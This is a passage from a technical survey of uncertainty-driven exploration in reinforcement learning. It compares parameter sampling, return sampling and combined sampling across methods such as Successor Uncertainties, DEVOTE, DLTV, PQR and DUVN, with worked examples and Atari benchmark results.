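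Luis and colleagues also give an example in which the chance of reaching an uncertain state is either 0.6 or 0.7, and that state's value has a variance of 25. A tighter bound that Zhou and colleagues published in 2020 gives the starting state a variance of 5.0 + 0.65 × 25 ≈ 21.3, while the exact variance is −0.6 + 0.65 × 25 ≈ 15.7. The bound is exact if both the environment and the policy are deterministic. In Luis and colleagues' experiments, agents learned from less data with the sharper estimates, but they used the variance for an optimistic bonus, not for Thompson sampling.

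Even the loose equation improves on a common alternative, which adds a bonus to every reward in proportion to the standard deviation of the reward estimate. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare two actions. One ends the episode with a single reward of variance σ², and the other leads through a chain of H states whose rewards each have variance σ²/H. After n tries of each, both action values have variance σ²/n, which is exactly what the uncertainty Bellman equation gives. The summed bonuses are σ/√n for the first action and σ√(H/n) for the second, so the agent has to try the chain H times as often before the bonuses are equal. In a simulation with H = 10 where the single reward was the better choice, the agent with bonuses took much longer to discover this.

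### Thompson sampling with the propagated variance

To choose an action, O'Donoghue and colleagues' agent draws a standard Gaussian ζ_b for each action b and takes the action with the highest

Q(s,b) + β ζ_b √u(s,b)

The deep version gives a DQN a small additional output network that predicts u. Its training target is the local uncertainty of the last layer's features plus γ² times the predicted u of the next state and action. This slowed the DQN by only about 10%.

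Replacing epsilon-greedy exploration with this rule improved DQN on 51 of 57 Atari games. The median score rose from 79% to 126% of a human expert's when the uncertainty updates used 150-step targets. That agent scored about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge after 500 million frames, getting several rooms into the game.

O'Donoghue and colleagues call the deep version a heuristic because Atari games revisit states, the policy keeps changing, and the local term is only an approximation. They set β, which controls the width of the draws, to 0.01 after a parameter sweep, so the scores do not show that u measures the posterior variance well.

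Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Successor Uncertainties* that the draws can have the correct variance everywhere and still be useless for a long plan, because the rule draws ζ separately for every action in every state. Suppose an agent can stop at any point for a known value of 0, or continue L times in a row to earn an unknown amount with posterior N(0,1). An agent that draws this amount once continues to the end if the draw is positive, which is half the time. With separate draws, it continues at each state with probability ½, so it reaches the end with probability 2^-L, or about one in a million for L = 20.

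Janz and colleagues proved this limit for any agent whose draws are independent across states and actions and symmetric around a common value in each state. Keeping the draws fixed for a whole episode does not help, because the agent visits each state only once. Increasing the variance does not help either, because the probability of a positive draw is still ½.

Thompson sampling depends on how often the draws favor each complete policy, so it doesn't need correct variances either. If an agent multiplied every sampled action value by 10, it would have 100 times the correct variance but choose exactly the same actions.

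To get consistent draws across states, Janz and colleagues express every action value through one shared vector w. The mean reward of a state and action is φ(s,a)ᵀw, where φ is a vector of learned features. If ψ(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of features from (s,a) onward, then Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)ᵀw. Bayesian linear regression gives a posterior for w, and a single draw of w sets the value of every state. In the two-state example, ψ(s₁) = φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂). If the two states have separate features and the reward at s₁ is known to be zero, the draw for s₁ is always γ times the draw for s₂.

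The method, Successor Uncertainties, was tested on a tree in which the agent had to choose correctly L times in a row and the correct action varied from state to state. The uncertainty Bellman equation and the last-layer method BDQN did no better than random actions. Successor Uncertainties and Bootstrapped DQN both solved large trees, but Bootstrapped DQN needed about 25 times as much computation to approach the performance of Successor Uncertainties. When the correct action is the same in every state, BDQN with a single neuron can ignore the state and solve a tree of any size in a median of one episode.

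Results on 49 Atari games were less one-sided. Scores are relative to a human player, with 0 for random play and 1 for the human:

| Method | Median score | Share of games above human level | Points in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with epsilon-greedy | 1.00 | 49% | 0 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation | 1.07 | 51% | 499 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 1.60 | 67% | 100 |
| Successor Uncertainties | 2.09 | 78% | 0 |

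Successor Uncertainties had the best median score but scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. The method treats the estimated transitions as certain, so it can underestimate how much the agent has left to learn.

### A posterior over all the parameters of one network

Epistemic value estimation (EVE) keeps draws consistent across states by sampling a whole network. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2023) uses a theorem from statistics that, with enough data, a posterior approaches a Gaussian around the best-fitting parameters. The Gaussian's covariance is I⁻¹/n, where n is the number of observations and I is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters. The full matrix is impossible to store for a large network, so the agent keeps only the diagonal, which it estimates from a running average of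 squared gradients.

At the start of each episode, the agent draws a set of parameters from this Gaussian and acts greedily on the resulting Q-values. During training, it draws another set, θ′, to compute the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′;θ′).

The squared gradients should reflect uncertainty about the whole return, but a target based on the next state's mean value would cover only the first step, so the agent adds random noise to the target when it computes them. Because the model fixes the variance of returns at 1, noisier targets produce larger gradients and therefore a narrower posterior. For the mean of one bandit action whose payoffs have standard deviation s, the formula gives a variance of 1/(ns²) after n observations, where the correct value is s²/n. The size of the added noise is a tuned setting, and in the experiments too large a value reduced exploration.

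On bsuite, a collection of 468 small test tasks, the agent matched an ensemble of 20 networks with prior functions while using a twentieth of the parameters. In DeepSea with N = 30, it reached the reward in more than 70% of its 10,000 episodes, while DQN failed to solve the task. To check the uncertainty estimates, Schmitt and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the action values after 100 random episodes in DeepSea. It was highest in states the agent had never visited and fell roughly as the number of visits rose.

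Replacing the sampled target with one computed from the best-fitting parameters caused a large drop in exploration, even though the agent still sampled its policy. Sampling the target can't give s₁ the correct spread in the two-state example, because the network fits one set of parameters to many sampled targets and learns their average. But it can make the value of s₁ optimistic. If s₂ has two actions whose sampled values are independent N(0,1), the higher one averages 0.56, so training raises the value of s₁ to 0.56γ. The agent then gives higher values to states that lead to uncertain ones, and losing this effect may explain much of the drop.

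### DEVOTE

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) identifies three reasons why such methods still work on some tasks and fail on others. Its algorithm, DEVOTE, includes a remedy for each. Like the ensembles with prior functions, DEVOTE adds a fixed random function g(s,a,z) to a trained network, where z is the number of the ensemble member.

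An ensemble's uncertainty can collapse between data points. In a regression test with three clusters of training data, both a bootstrapped ensemble and an ensemble with random networks as priors had low uncertainty in the gaps between clusters, although their predictions there were poor. The random networks were close to straight lines over that range. A straight line that cancels the prior at two clusters also cancels it between them, so the ensemble members no longer disagree there.

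DEVOTE instead builds each prior from random cosine waves to approximate a random function whose values at points a distance d apart have correlation exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ is a hyperparameter. If training cancels the prior perfectly at one point, a fraction 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²) of the prior's variance should remain at distance d from that point, which is 22% at d = ℓ/2 and 98% at d = 2ℓ.

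Diaz-Bone and colleagues then removed the middle third of eight real data sets and measured how often a method assigned more uncertainty to a badly predicted point from the gap than to a familiar point. The wave priors scored 0.844, the random-network priors 0.749 and the bootstrapped ensemble 0.734. The wave priors were therefore better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which matters most for exploration, but the bootstrapped ensemble's uncertainty had the highest correlation with the actual errors, 0.30 compared with 0.18 for the wave priors.

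The prior also leaks into the Bellman target. If the action value is f + g, where f is the trained network, the usual training loss makes f learn as if the reward were

r + γg(s′,a′,z) − g(s,a,z)

If the values of g in the two states are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1, the added terms have a standard deviation of about 1.4, far larger than the penalties in DeepSea. Along a path, the added terms cancel except for the prior at the starting state, so exact learning would remove them. But a network learns only approximately, and bootstrapping carries its errors back to earlier states.

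DEVOTE avoids this by splitting the trained network into three parts with separate losses:

- The base b(s,a) learns the ordinary action value from the real rewards.
- The corrector c(s,a,z) learns to equal −g(s,a,z) wherever there is data.
- The bootstrap network h(s,a,z) learns the target γ(h + c + g)(s′,a′,z), which is the uncertainty still left further on.

The sum b + h + c + g is the action value for member z. In the two-state example, c + g is close to 0 at s₁, which the agent has visited, but still has a standard deviation of about 1 at s₂. Each member's target for h(s₁) is γ times its own c + g at s₂, so V(s₁) has the correct standard deviation of γ.

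To test the split, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a policy for swinging up a pole and trained only the value networks. With separate losses, uncertainty was low in states the policy visited often and high elsewhere, while the usual loss gave nearly uniform uncertainty. The predicted values were also closer to the actual returns with separate losses. On a simulated running robot, separate losses improved the uncertainty only for length scales of 2.5 or more.

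The third failure is that networks lose the ability to adapt. Exploration removes the novelty the agent was pursuing, so the training targets for h and the exploring policy keep changing. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, a growing share of the policy's neurons became almost inactive, and the agent stopped before it had explored the other arm. DEVOTE periodically moves the weights of these two networks part of the way to new random values and leaves the base network unchanged. In the maze, stronger resets increased the area the agent covered. A moderate reset nearly eliminated inactive neurons but didn't restore full exploration, so inactive neurons don't fully explain the failure.

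DEVOTE's exploring policy maximizes the base value plus a bonus, averaged over all members z, instead of following one sampled member as Thompson sampling does. DEVOTE also passes back the absolute value of c + g, so positive and negative leftovers can't cancel. This worked better in the experiments than passing back signed values, but it reintroduces the excess that O'Donoghue and colleagues criticized in summed bonuses. For a chain of 10 states with independent, equally uncertain leftovers, the absolute values add up to about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the signed sum.

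Without rewards, DEVOTE covered more of the state space than every other method in a spiral maze and with the running robot, and it matched the best of them in DeepSea with N = 50. It also earned the highest return in two robot tasks where the obvious reward led to a dead end. Each result is an average over five runs. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose the length scale for each environment from four values after a preliminary sweep. Coverage depended strongly on this choice in the maze, where 1 was best, and with the running robot, where 7.5 was best.

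One of the competing agents used Thompson sampling, with an ensemble that had random-network priors and the usual loss. It did well in the spiral maze but gained little elsewhere. This agent differs from DEVOTE in its priors, loss, resets and exploration rule, and the study did not include an agent that samples one of DEVOTE's own value networks per episode.

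## Sampling from the distribution of returns

The methods in the last three sections sample values that reflect uncertainty about the mean return. Return sampling instead draws from the distribution of returns, so the network has to learn a whole distribution for each action.

### Three ways to represent returns

Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network with the distributional Bellman equation:

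Z(s,a) = R + γZ(S′,A′)

The capital letters mark random quantities: the reward R, the next state S′ and the next action A′.

For a fixed policy, repeated updates with this equation converge to the true return distributions from any starting guess. Each full update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The error is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average gap between matching quantiles of two distributions. With γ = 0.9, 44 updates remove at least 99% of the error.

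Cho, Han and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pitfall of Optimism* that this guarantee no longer holds when A′ is the action with the highest mean, as in Q-learning. The means still converge, but the distributions may not. Suppose one next action always returns 0.5 and another returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both means are 0.5, so a tiny error in either estimate decides which action counts as best, and the learned distribution flips between the two actions' distributions. An agent that uses the spread of the learned distribution to explore is therefore relying on something less stable than the means.

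A network cannot output an arbitrary distribution, so the designer picks a family:

- **Gaussian.** The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation. For the coin toss between 0 and 1, both can be right (0.5 and 0.5), but about two thirds of the probability then lies between 0 and 1, where no return ever falls.
- **Categorical.** The designer fixes a grid of possible returns, or atoms, and the network learns a probability for each. C51, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in 2017, has 51 atoms. It represents the coin toss exactly if 0 and 1 are on the grid.
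- **Quantile.** The probabilities are fixed and the locations are free. The network outputs N returns, each with probability 1/N. Half of them settle at 0 and half at 1. QR-DQN, the quantile version of the deep Q-network, works this way.

The categorical form needs an extra step because r + γz usually falls between two atoms. The algorithm splits the probability between these atoms in proportion to how close each one is. With atoms at 0, 0.5 and 1, a return that is always 0.9 becomes 80% on 1 and 20% on 0.5. The mean is still 0.9, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.2. A finer grid makes this false spread smaller.

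To estimate the quantile at level τ, the quantile form uses a loss that equals τu when a target is above the estimate by u and (1 − τ)u when it is below by u. Each target above the estimate therefore pulls it up with strength τ, and each target below pulls it down with strength 1 − τ. The pulls balance when a share τ of the targets lies below the estimate, which is the definition of the quantile. QR-DQN uses a version of this loss that is smooth near zero.

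### Why a wide spread might be worth exploring

The argument for sampling returns in deterministic environments is that the spread in returns comes from the agent's own policy, which the agent can change. Suppose action A always returns 0.6. Action B leads to a second state, where one choice returns 1 and the other returns 0, and the agent currently picks between them at random. B's mean return is 0.5, so an agent that compares means takes A. An agent that samples returns draws a 1 for B half the time and then takes B. This gives it more practice in the second state, and once it always makes the right choice there, the distribution for B narrows to 1 and the agent takes B every time. Moerland and colleagues argue that the upper end of the distribution is what matters in deterministic environments, because it indicates what the agent could achieve.

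If the environment tosses the coin instead, the learned distribution for B is identical at first, but it never narrows, and the agent keeps taking B half the time. The agent cannot tell from the distribution which of the two situations it is in.

The argument also depends on which next action the training target uses. The agents in Moerland and colleagues' 2017 experiments used SARSA, which builds the target from the next action the agent took, so the distribution includes the randomness in the agent's own choices. C51 and QR-DQN build the target from the best next action. Once such an agent has learned the action values in the second state, it values B at 1 without sampling returns. In a deterministic environment, leaving ties aside, its distributions should narrow to single points, and any width that remains comes from incomplete learning.

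In a sparse-reward task such as the chain, every return is zero until the agent first reaches the end. Until then, the spread in predicted returns that drives exploration must come from the network's initial outputs.

### Checking the Gaussian update

Moerland and colleagues' 2017 network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each action. For a transition to s′ followed by action a′, training minimizes

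(r + γμ(s′,a′) − μ(s,a))² + (γσ(s′,a′) − σ(s,a))²

The second term moves the standard deviation toward γ times that of the next action. The derivation treats the next return as an average over the possible next actions, weighted by their probabilities. But the agent takes only one next action, so the next return is a mixture. If the reward and the next state are fixed, the variance of the return is

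γ² (average of σ′² + variance of μ′)

where both terms run over the policy's next actions. The 2017 update leaves out the variance of the means.

Suppose the reward is 0, γ = 1, and a fair coin flip picks the next action from two, one that always returns 1 and one that always returns 0. The true standard deviation of the return is 0.5. Both next actions have σ′ = 0, so the 2017 target for σ is always 0. The loss is smallest at μ = 0.5 and σ = 0, so the network learns to predict a return of exactly 0.5, which never occurs.

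The 2018 follow-up derives the same target, γσ′, but trains with the cross-entropy between the target distribution and the prediction:

½ log(2πσ²) + (σ_q² + (μ_q − μ)²)/(2σ²)

Here μ_q and σ_q are the mean and standard deviation of the target. In the example, σ_q is 0 and μ_q is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The average loss is smallest at μ = 0.5, where (μ_q − μ)² is always 0.25. What remains is

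½ log(2πσ²) + 0.25/(2σ²)

Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives 1/σ = 0.25/σ³, so σ² = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the correct value. In general, the loss is smallest when σ² equals the average of σ_q² + (μ_q − μ)², which is the variance of the mixture. The (μ_q − μ)² term adds back the variance that the derivation left out. This works only because each target uses a single sampled next action. If the agent averaged over the next actions first, μ_q would always be 0.5 and the loss would again give σ = 0.

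Under the 2017 loss, the widths therefore contain almost no information about the spread of returns. Each width moves toward γ times the next width, and the width after the end of an episode is 0. With enough training, every width goes to 0, even if the policy keeps choosing actions at random. Until then, an action's width depends mostly on its starting value, whose influence fades as the zero widths at the ends of episodes propagate back to earlier states.

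This helps exploration, but for a different reason from the one above. In the chain task, a wrong action ends the episode, so its target width is 0 from the first try. The correct action leads to a state whose return distributions are still about as wide as they were at initialization, so its own distribution stays wide. The width therefore depends on whether the agent has followed an action to its end, which is closer to parameter uncertainty than to return uncertainty. Moerland and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 2018, observing that distributions narrow quickly for actions that end the episode.

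Moerland and colleagues remark in the 2017 paper that they also tried drawing sample returns from the next state's distribution and fitting the network to them by maximum likelihood, which does recover the 0.5. The results were comparable, as one would expect if they came mostly from the fading of the starting width under both methods.

The two losses also fail differently when payoffs are noisy. In a one-step problem whose payoff has a standard deviation of 1, training with the cross-entropy loss brings σ to 1 and keeps it there, so return sampling never stops exploring. Under the 2017 loss, the target for σ is 0 regardless of the noise. If each update moves σ a tenth of the way to its target, a starting σ of 1 falls to 0.005 after 50 updates. The uncertainty about the mean after 50 payoffs is still 0.14, so the agent would stop exploring too early.

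### The 2018 experiments

Moerland and colleagues tested Gaussian, categorical and Gaussian-mixture outputs on the random chain, where the correct action varies from state to state, and averaged the results over 10 runs. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε fixed at 0.05 learned slowly on the short chain and not at all on longer ones. The agents with return distributions consistently solved chains of up to 100 states, which they believed no neural network had done before. The mixture was less stable than the other two. They suggest the cause may be its loss, a squared distance between densities, which they used because cross-entropy has no closed form for mixtures.

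In a chain of 7 states, the categorical return distributions were almost uniform after 2 episodes. After 28, the distributions for the wrong actions had narrowed toward 0 faster than those for the correct ones, and the distribution for the correct action in the last state had begun to move toward 1. By episode 68, the agent consistently took the right path. An agent choosing actions at random would fail in 63 episodes on average before first finding the reward.

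The chain agents did not use Thompson sampling. They took the action with the highest μ + cσ, an upper-confidence rule, with c drawn between 1.7 and 2.3 for each action. This probably matters a lot at length 100. Suppose the return distributions of the wrong actions have narrowed to a certain 0, while those of the correct actions still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The upper-confidence rule scores the correct action at 1.7 or more and the wrong one at 0, so the agent makes all 99 correct choices in one episode. A sampled return for the correct action is positive only half the time, so Thompson sampling completes the chain with probability 2^-99, the same as choosing at random. Janz and colleagues proved this limit for independent draws. Even if optimistic starting values raised the chance of a correct choice to 90% per state, the agent would complete the chain in only about 3 of every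 100,000 episodes.

The result at length 100 therefore supports optimism based on a slowly fading width, not return sampling. The 2017 agents, which used Thompson sampling, had trouble at that length, but they also had a different loss and smaller networks.

Moerland and colleagues used Thompson sampling on FrozenLake, a task in which the agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. They made the task deterministic by removing the random slipping in the standard version. Averaged over 5 runs, the return-based agents learned better than epsilon-greedy. The experiments compared return-based exploration only with epsilon-greedy, so they do not show whether it beats methods based on parameter uncertainty, such as an ensemble.

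### Decaying the bonus

In a stochastic environment, an accurate return distribution stays wide even after the agent has learned everything. Thompson sampling from this distribution therefore has linear regret, as in the one-step bandit. Upper-confidence rules based on it have the same problem.

In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested an agent that maximized the estimated mean plus a constant multiple of the estimated standard deviation. In a bandit with 10 actions, where payoffs had a standard deviation of 1 for the best action and 5 for the others, the agent kept choosing noisy actions. For example, if the best action has mean 1 and another has mean 0, a multiplier of 1 gives the best action a score of 2 and the other a score of 5.

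Their remedy was to multiply the standard deviation by a factor that shrinks over time:

c_t = c √(log t / t)

In the example with c = 1, the best action has the higher score from round 68 on. The factor follows the rate at which errors in estimated quantiles shrink with more data.

But t counts all the agent's steps, while the uncertainty about an action depends on how often the agent has tried that action. By round 10,000, c_t is 0.03, so an action with noise of 1 gets a bonus of about 0.03. If the agent has tried that action only 5 times, its mean is still uncertain by about 0.45. The classic upper-confidence rule for bandits avoids this problem by dividing by the number of times the agent has tried each action.

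Mavrin and colleagues also replaced the full variance with the spread above the median, arguing that optimism concerns only the upper tail and that the distributions QR-DQN learned in the game Pong were mostly asymmetric. This did much better than the full variance in a bandit with skewed payoffs. The result is surprising because, as they describe the test, the best action had a long lower tail and the others had long upper tails, so the upper-tail bonus should have favored the wrong actions.

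The deep version, DLTV (decaying left truncated variance), is QR-DQN with this bonus in place of epsilon-greedy. Over 49 Atari games, with three runs of 40 million frames each, its cumulative reward was on average 483% higher than QR-DQN's. A few games can dominate such an average, and the gain in Venture was particularly large, but the median score relative to humans also improved. Because both agents learned with the same kind of quantile network, the comparison isolates the effect of exploration better than a comparison with DQN would. When the bonus multiplier was held constant instead of decaying, performance in Venture dropped sharply. In CARLA, a driving simulator, DLTV reached near-optimal reward twice as fast as QR-DQN.

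*Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) kept the decaying rule but estimated the variance more accurately, which made exploration more efficient in Atari games. The more accurate variance still mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Randomizing the attitude to risk

Cho and colleagues showed that decay alone does not remove the preference for noise. In their test, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five states. The left end gives a reward of about 10, and the right end gives about 5 or about 13 with equal probability, for a mean of 9. With γ = 0.9 and two moves to either end, going left is worth 8.1 and going right 7.3. DLTV learned the return distribution on the right accurately but had too little experience of the left to estimate its distribution, and it kept going right.

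Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to the schedule. They say it had already pushed the agent toward exploitation by step 20,000, when the agent began to see other actions. The formula suggests instead that the exploration bonus was still too large. They set c = 50, so c_t is still 1.1 at step 20,000. The upper-tail spread on the right is about 3.2, which gives a bonus of 3.6, while the left has an advantage of only 0.8. Even an agent that knew both distributions perfectly would prefer the right until about step 500,000. Reducing c would shorten this period, but the suitable value depends on the scale of the rewards and the noise, which the agent does not know in advance.

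Cho and colleagues fixed the failure with one change. They multiplied the bonus coefficient by a draw from N(0,1), so the agent sometimes favored spread and sometimes avoided it. If all actions share the draw, the agent with perfect knowledge would go left about 59% of the time at step 20,000 instead of never. In the experiment, this version eventually found the better end.

Their main method, perturbed quantile regression (PQR), randomizes the risk attitude more generally. It works as follows:

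1. The agent draws random weights for the N quantiles from a Dirichlet distribution whose settings put most of the weight on a small share of them.
2. It mixes these weights with equal weights. The random part has strength Δ_t, which shrinks slightly faster than 1/t.
3. It computes the weighted average of each action's quantiles and takes the action with the highest result.

The agent may compare actions mainly by their good outcomes at one step and mainly by their bad outcomes at another. The training target uses the same rule to pick the next action but takes that action's unweighted distribution, so the weights do not distort the returns.

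PQR is very different from return sampling because it uses the same weights for all actions. In the bandit with means of 1.0 and 0.5 and noise of 1, every quantile of the better action is 0.5 higher than the matching quantile of the worse one. Any set of weights therefore favors the better action, and once the agent has learned the distributions, it never picks the worse one. Return sampling draws independently for each action and picks the worse one 36% of the time.

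Cho and colleagues proved that the expected values converge to the optimal values if the sum of all the Δ_t is finite. The proof assumes repeated exact updates of every state and action, so it shows that the random weights do not bias the final values, but not that the agent will visit enough states to learn them. As in DLTV, exploration shrinks over time regardless of how often the agent has tried an action.

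On 55 Atari games with 50 million frames, the scores as percentages of a human player's were:

| Agent | Median, random idle start | Median, sticky actions | Mean, random idle start | Mean, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 118% | 93% | 559% | 562% |
| IQN | 131% | 124% | 902% | 940% |
| Rainbow | 154% | 123% | 1,160% | 965% |
| PQR | 124% | 123% | 1,121% | 962% |

IQN is a more flexible quantile network, and Rainbow combines several improvements to DQN. Under sticky actions, the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25, which makes the environment random. PQR's mean score was nearly double that of QR-DQN, which differs from it mainly in exploration. PQR's median score was only 6 points higher than QR-DQN's without sticky actions but 30 points higher with them, where a fixed preference for actions with widely spread returns should do the most harm.

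*Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes an intermediate approach. It starts with a risk-seeking agent and gradually reduces its risk-seeking, much as epsilon-greedy schedules lower ε. The agent still favors noisy actions early on, whereas PQR does not systematically seek or avoid risk at any stage.

### Return distributions in recent work

A distributional agent may explore differently even if it ignores the spread when it acts. *Interpreting Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) splits the categorical loss into a term that fits the mean and a cross-entropy that fits the rest of the distribution. In an actor-critic version, where a separate network learns the policy, the cross-entropy acts like an extra reward for actions whose return distribution the critic predicts poorly. But a cross-entropy is the sum of the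 prediction error and the entropy of the target. In a random environment, that entropy remains even if learning reduces the error, so part of the bonus rewards actions for having noisy returns.

*ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) shows the limitation of the learned variance exactly in an example where the agent first chooses a side and then one of several actions with Gaussian rewards of variance σ². After N tries of each action, the agent passes back the observed distribution of the action with the best average. The expected variance of that distribution is σ², regardless of N. The observed variance fluctuates around σ² with a variance of 2σ⁴/(N − 1), which shrinks as N grows. For σ = 1, the estimate is typically off by 0.71 after 5 tries and by 0.14 after 101.

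Döring and colleagues instead use the variance to reduce overestimation. Q-learning overestimates values because it takes the maximum over noisy estimates, and the bias is larger where the variance is larger. Their agent therefore shifts toward double Q-learning in states and actions with high variance. They deliberately left exploration unchanged, to avoid mixing its effect with that of the bias reduction.

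*Value Flows* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also uses the return variance, which it treats as aleatoric, to guide learning instead of action choice. It replaces atoms and quantiles with a flow model, which gradually transforms random noise into samples of the return, and gives more weight in training to transitions with high return variance. On 62 tasks in which the agent learns from stored data, sometimes followed by new experience, its success rates averaged 1.3 times those of earlier methods.

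In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) train a network to learn a distribution over the scale of the error at each quantile, and argue that this produces randomness similar to Thompson sampling. However, the agent does not choose actions by drawing from its uncertainty, as it would in Thompson sampling. The loss averages over the scale in closed form, the policy maximizes the mean, and the deep version explores by adding noise to its actions.

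Their experiments also include a version of RiverSwim in which the agent observes two coordinates but only one combination of them matters. A tabular quantile agent and posterior sampling with an explicit model of the environment both failed as the distance to the goal grew. The new method kept working because it groups states that behave alike. When grouping offered no advantage, the three performed similarly at long distances. This suggests that the gain came from representation rather than from better use of the return distribution for exploration. The latest dedicated exploration method that Akgül and colleagues list for distributional reinforcement learning is by Cho and colleagues (2023).

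Other recent work treats the spread of returns as part of the goal. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes agents that maximize the expected value of f(c + G), where c is the reward collected so far, G is the remaining return and f is a chosen utility function. If f gives disproportionate weight to large outcomes, maximizing this objective leads the agent to seek spread even when there is nothing left to learn.

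Agents with such objectives still need to explore, and they use a separate signal to do so. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (2025) describes an agent that maximizes a chosen quantile of the return, such as the median, and is optimistic about transition probabilities that its data leave uncertain. This optimism therefore fades as the agent visits states more often, while the spread of returns can remain.

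With neural networks, the usual substitute is disagreement within an ensemble of quantile networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives* (2026) adds a bonus to actions on which the networks disagree about the objective. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses the same kind of ensemble to measure uncertainty about both rewards and safety costs. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) separates the variance into the networks' disagreement and the spread of their average distribution. If every network predicts a return of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the disagreement is zero even though the returns vary.

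## Sampling parameters and returns together, and the direct test of all three

Parameter sampling needs randomness in the network's parameters, and return sampling needs a network that outputs a distribution over returns. A single network can meet both requirements. In 2017, Moerland and colleagues built one, the Double Uncertain Value Network (DUVN), and compared combined sampling with parameter sampling alone and return sampling alone.

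### How the DUVN picks an action

The DUVN has a separate three-layer subnetwork for each action, with 128 units in each hidden layer. Each subnetwork outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian return distribution. Dropout on the hidden layers represents uncertainty about the parameters, and each random pattern of switched-off units, or mask, counts as one sample of the parameters.

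The agent picks an action in three steps:

1. It draws a dropout mask.
2. It computes μ and σ for each action under that mask and draws one return per action from N(μ, σ²).
3. It takes the action with the highest draw.

Parameter sampling replaces the draw in step 2 with the predicted mean. Return sampling skips step 1 and uses the current parameters unchanged.

Moerland and colleagues give each action its own subnetwork to keep the actions' uncertainties separate, and assume the actions' posteriors are independent. The agent therefore cannot represent uncertainty that two actions share.

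The table shows what two subnetworks might output under four masks each:

| Draw | μ for action A | σ for action A | μ for action B | σ for action B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.3 |

Suppose the agent gets draw 3 for A and draw 1 for B. With parameter sampling, it compares the means, 0.56 for A and 0.36 for B, and takes A. With combined sampling, it also samples a return for each action. If A's return is half a standard deviation above its mean and B's is 1.2 standard deviations above, the agent compares 0.56 + 0.05 = 0.61 with 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 and takes B.

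### Splitting the variance

The variance of a combined draw is the sum of two terms:

Var(draw) = average of σ² over masks + variance of μ over masks

The first term, the return variance, is 0.01 for A and 0.09 for B. The second, the parameter variance, is 0.09 for A and 0.01 for B. Both actions have a mean of 0.5 and a total variance of 0.10, but most of A's variance comes from the agent's uncertainty about A's mean, while most of B's comes from the spread of its returns.

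Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divided the total variance differently for networks that output quantiles. Their parameter variance is the variance of each quantile across parameter draws, averaged over the quantiles. Their return variance is the variance across quantiles after each quantile is averaged over the parameter draws. These two terms also add up to the total, and they match the two above when σ is the same under every mask, as it is for A and B. In their split, the total is all parameter variance when there is no data and all return variance when data is unlimited.

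Suppose a third action, C, always returns 0.8. The next table gives the probability that a draw for A or B exceeds 0.8. It assumes that the means are Gaussian across all possible masks, that 100 times as much data divides the parameter variance by 100, and that the return variance comes from the environment.

| Variant | A, now | B, now | A, with 100 times the data | B, with 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
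| Parameter sampling | 16% | 0.1% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Return sampling | 0.1% | 16% | 0.1% | 16% |
| Combined sampling | 17% | 17% | 0.2% | 16% |

At first, trying A is sensible because its true mean has a 16% chance of exceeding 0.8. The mean of B has only a 0.1% chance, so the agent learns almost nothing by trying it. Combined sampling tries both equally often because it uses only the final draw, which doesn't show whether the spread came from uncertainty about the mean or randomness in the returns. With more data, it mostly stops trying A but keeps trying B, losing 0.3 in expected return each time.

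Trying B would make sense if the spread in its returns came from the agent's own later choices, which is the case Moerland and colleagues had in mind. But the present data would give the same probabilities either way.

The two terms can also affect each other in a deterministic environment. If the right choice in the last state returns 1, the wrong one returns 0, and sampling noise makes the agent choose wrongly 5% of the time, the return from the state before has a standard deviation of 0.22. The return variance can therefore disappear only once the parameter variance is too small to cause mistakes.

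### What the training target passes back

The DUVN's training target averages the next state's return distribution over the parameters:

Z(s,a) = r + γ ∫ Z_φ(s′,a′) p(φ | data) dφ

where φ stands for the network's parameters. In practice, the agent draws a mask for the next state, computes μ′ and σ′ for the next action, and trains toward a mean of r + γμ′ and a standard deviation of γσ′. Repeated updates with different masks approximate the integral. Moerland and colleagues expected the target to carry mostly uncertainty early in training and true return distributions later.

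But the squared loss they used drops the parameter variance. Suppose the reward is 0, γ = 1 and the next action is A from the first table. The four masks give target means of 0.08, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.92, each with a target standard deviation of 0.1. The loss is smallest at μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, which keeps the return variance of 0.01 but drops the parameter variance of 0.09. The full distribution has a standard deviation of √0.10 ≈ 0.32. The 2017 loss also drops the spread between next actions, and the cross-entropy loss from 2018 would correct both errors.

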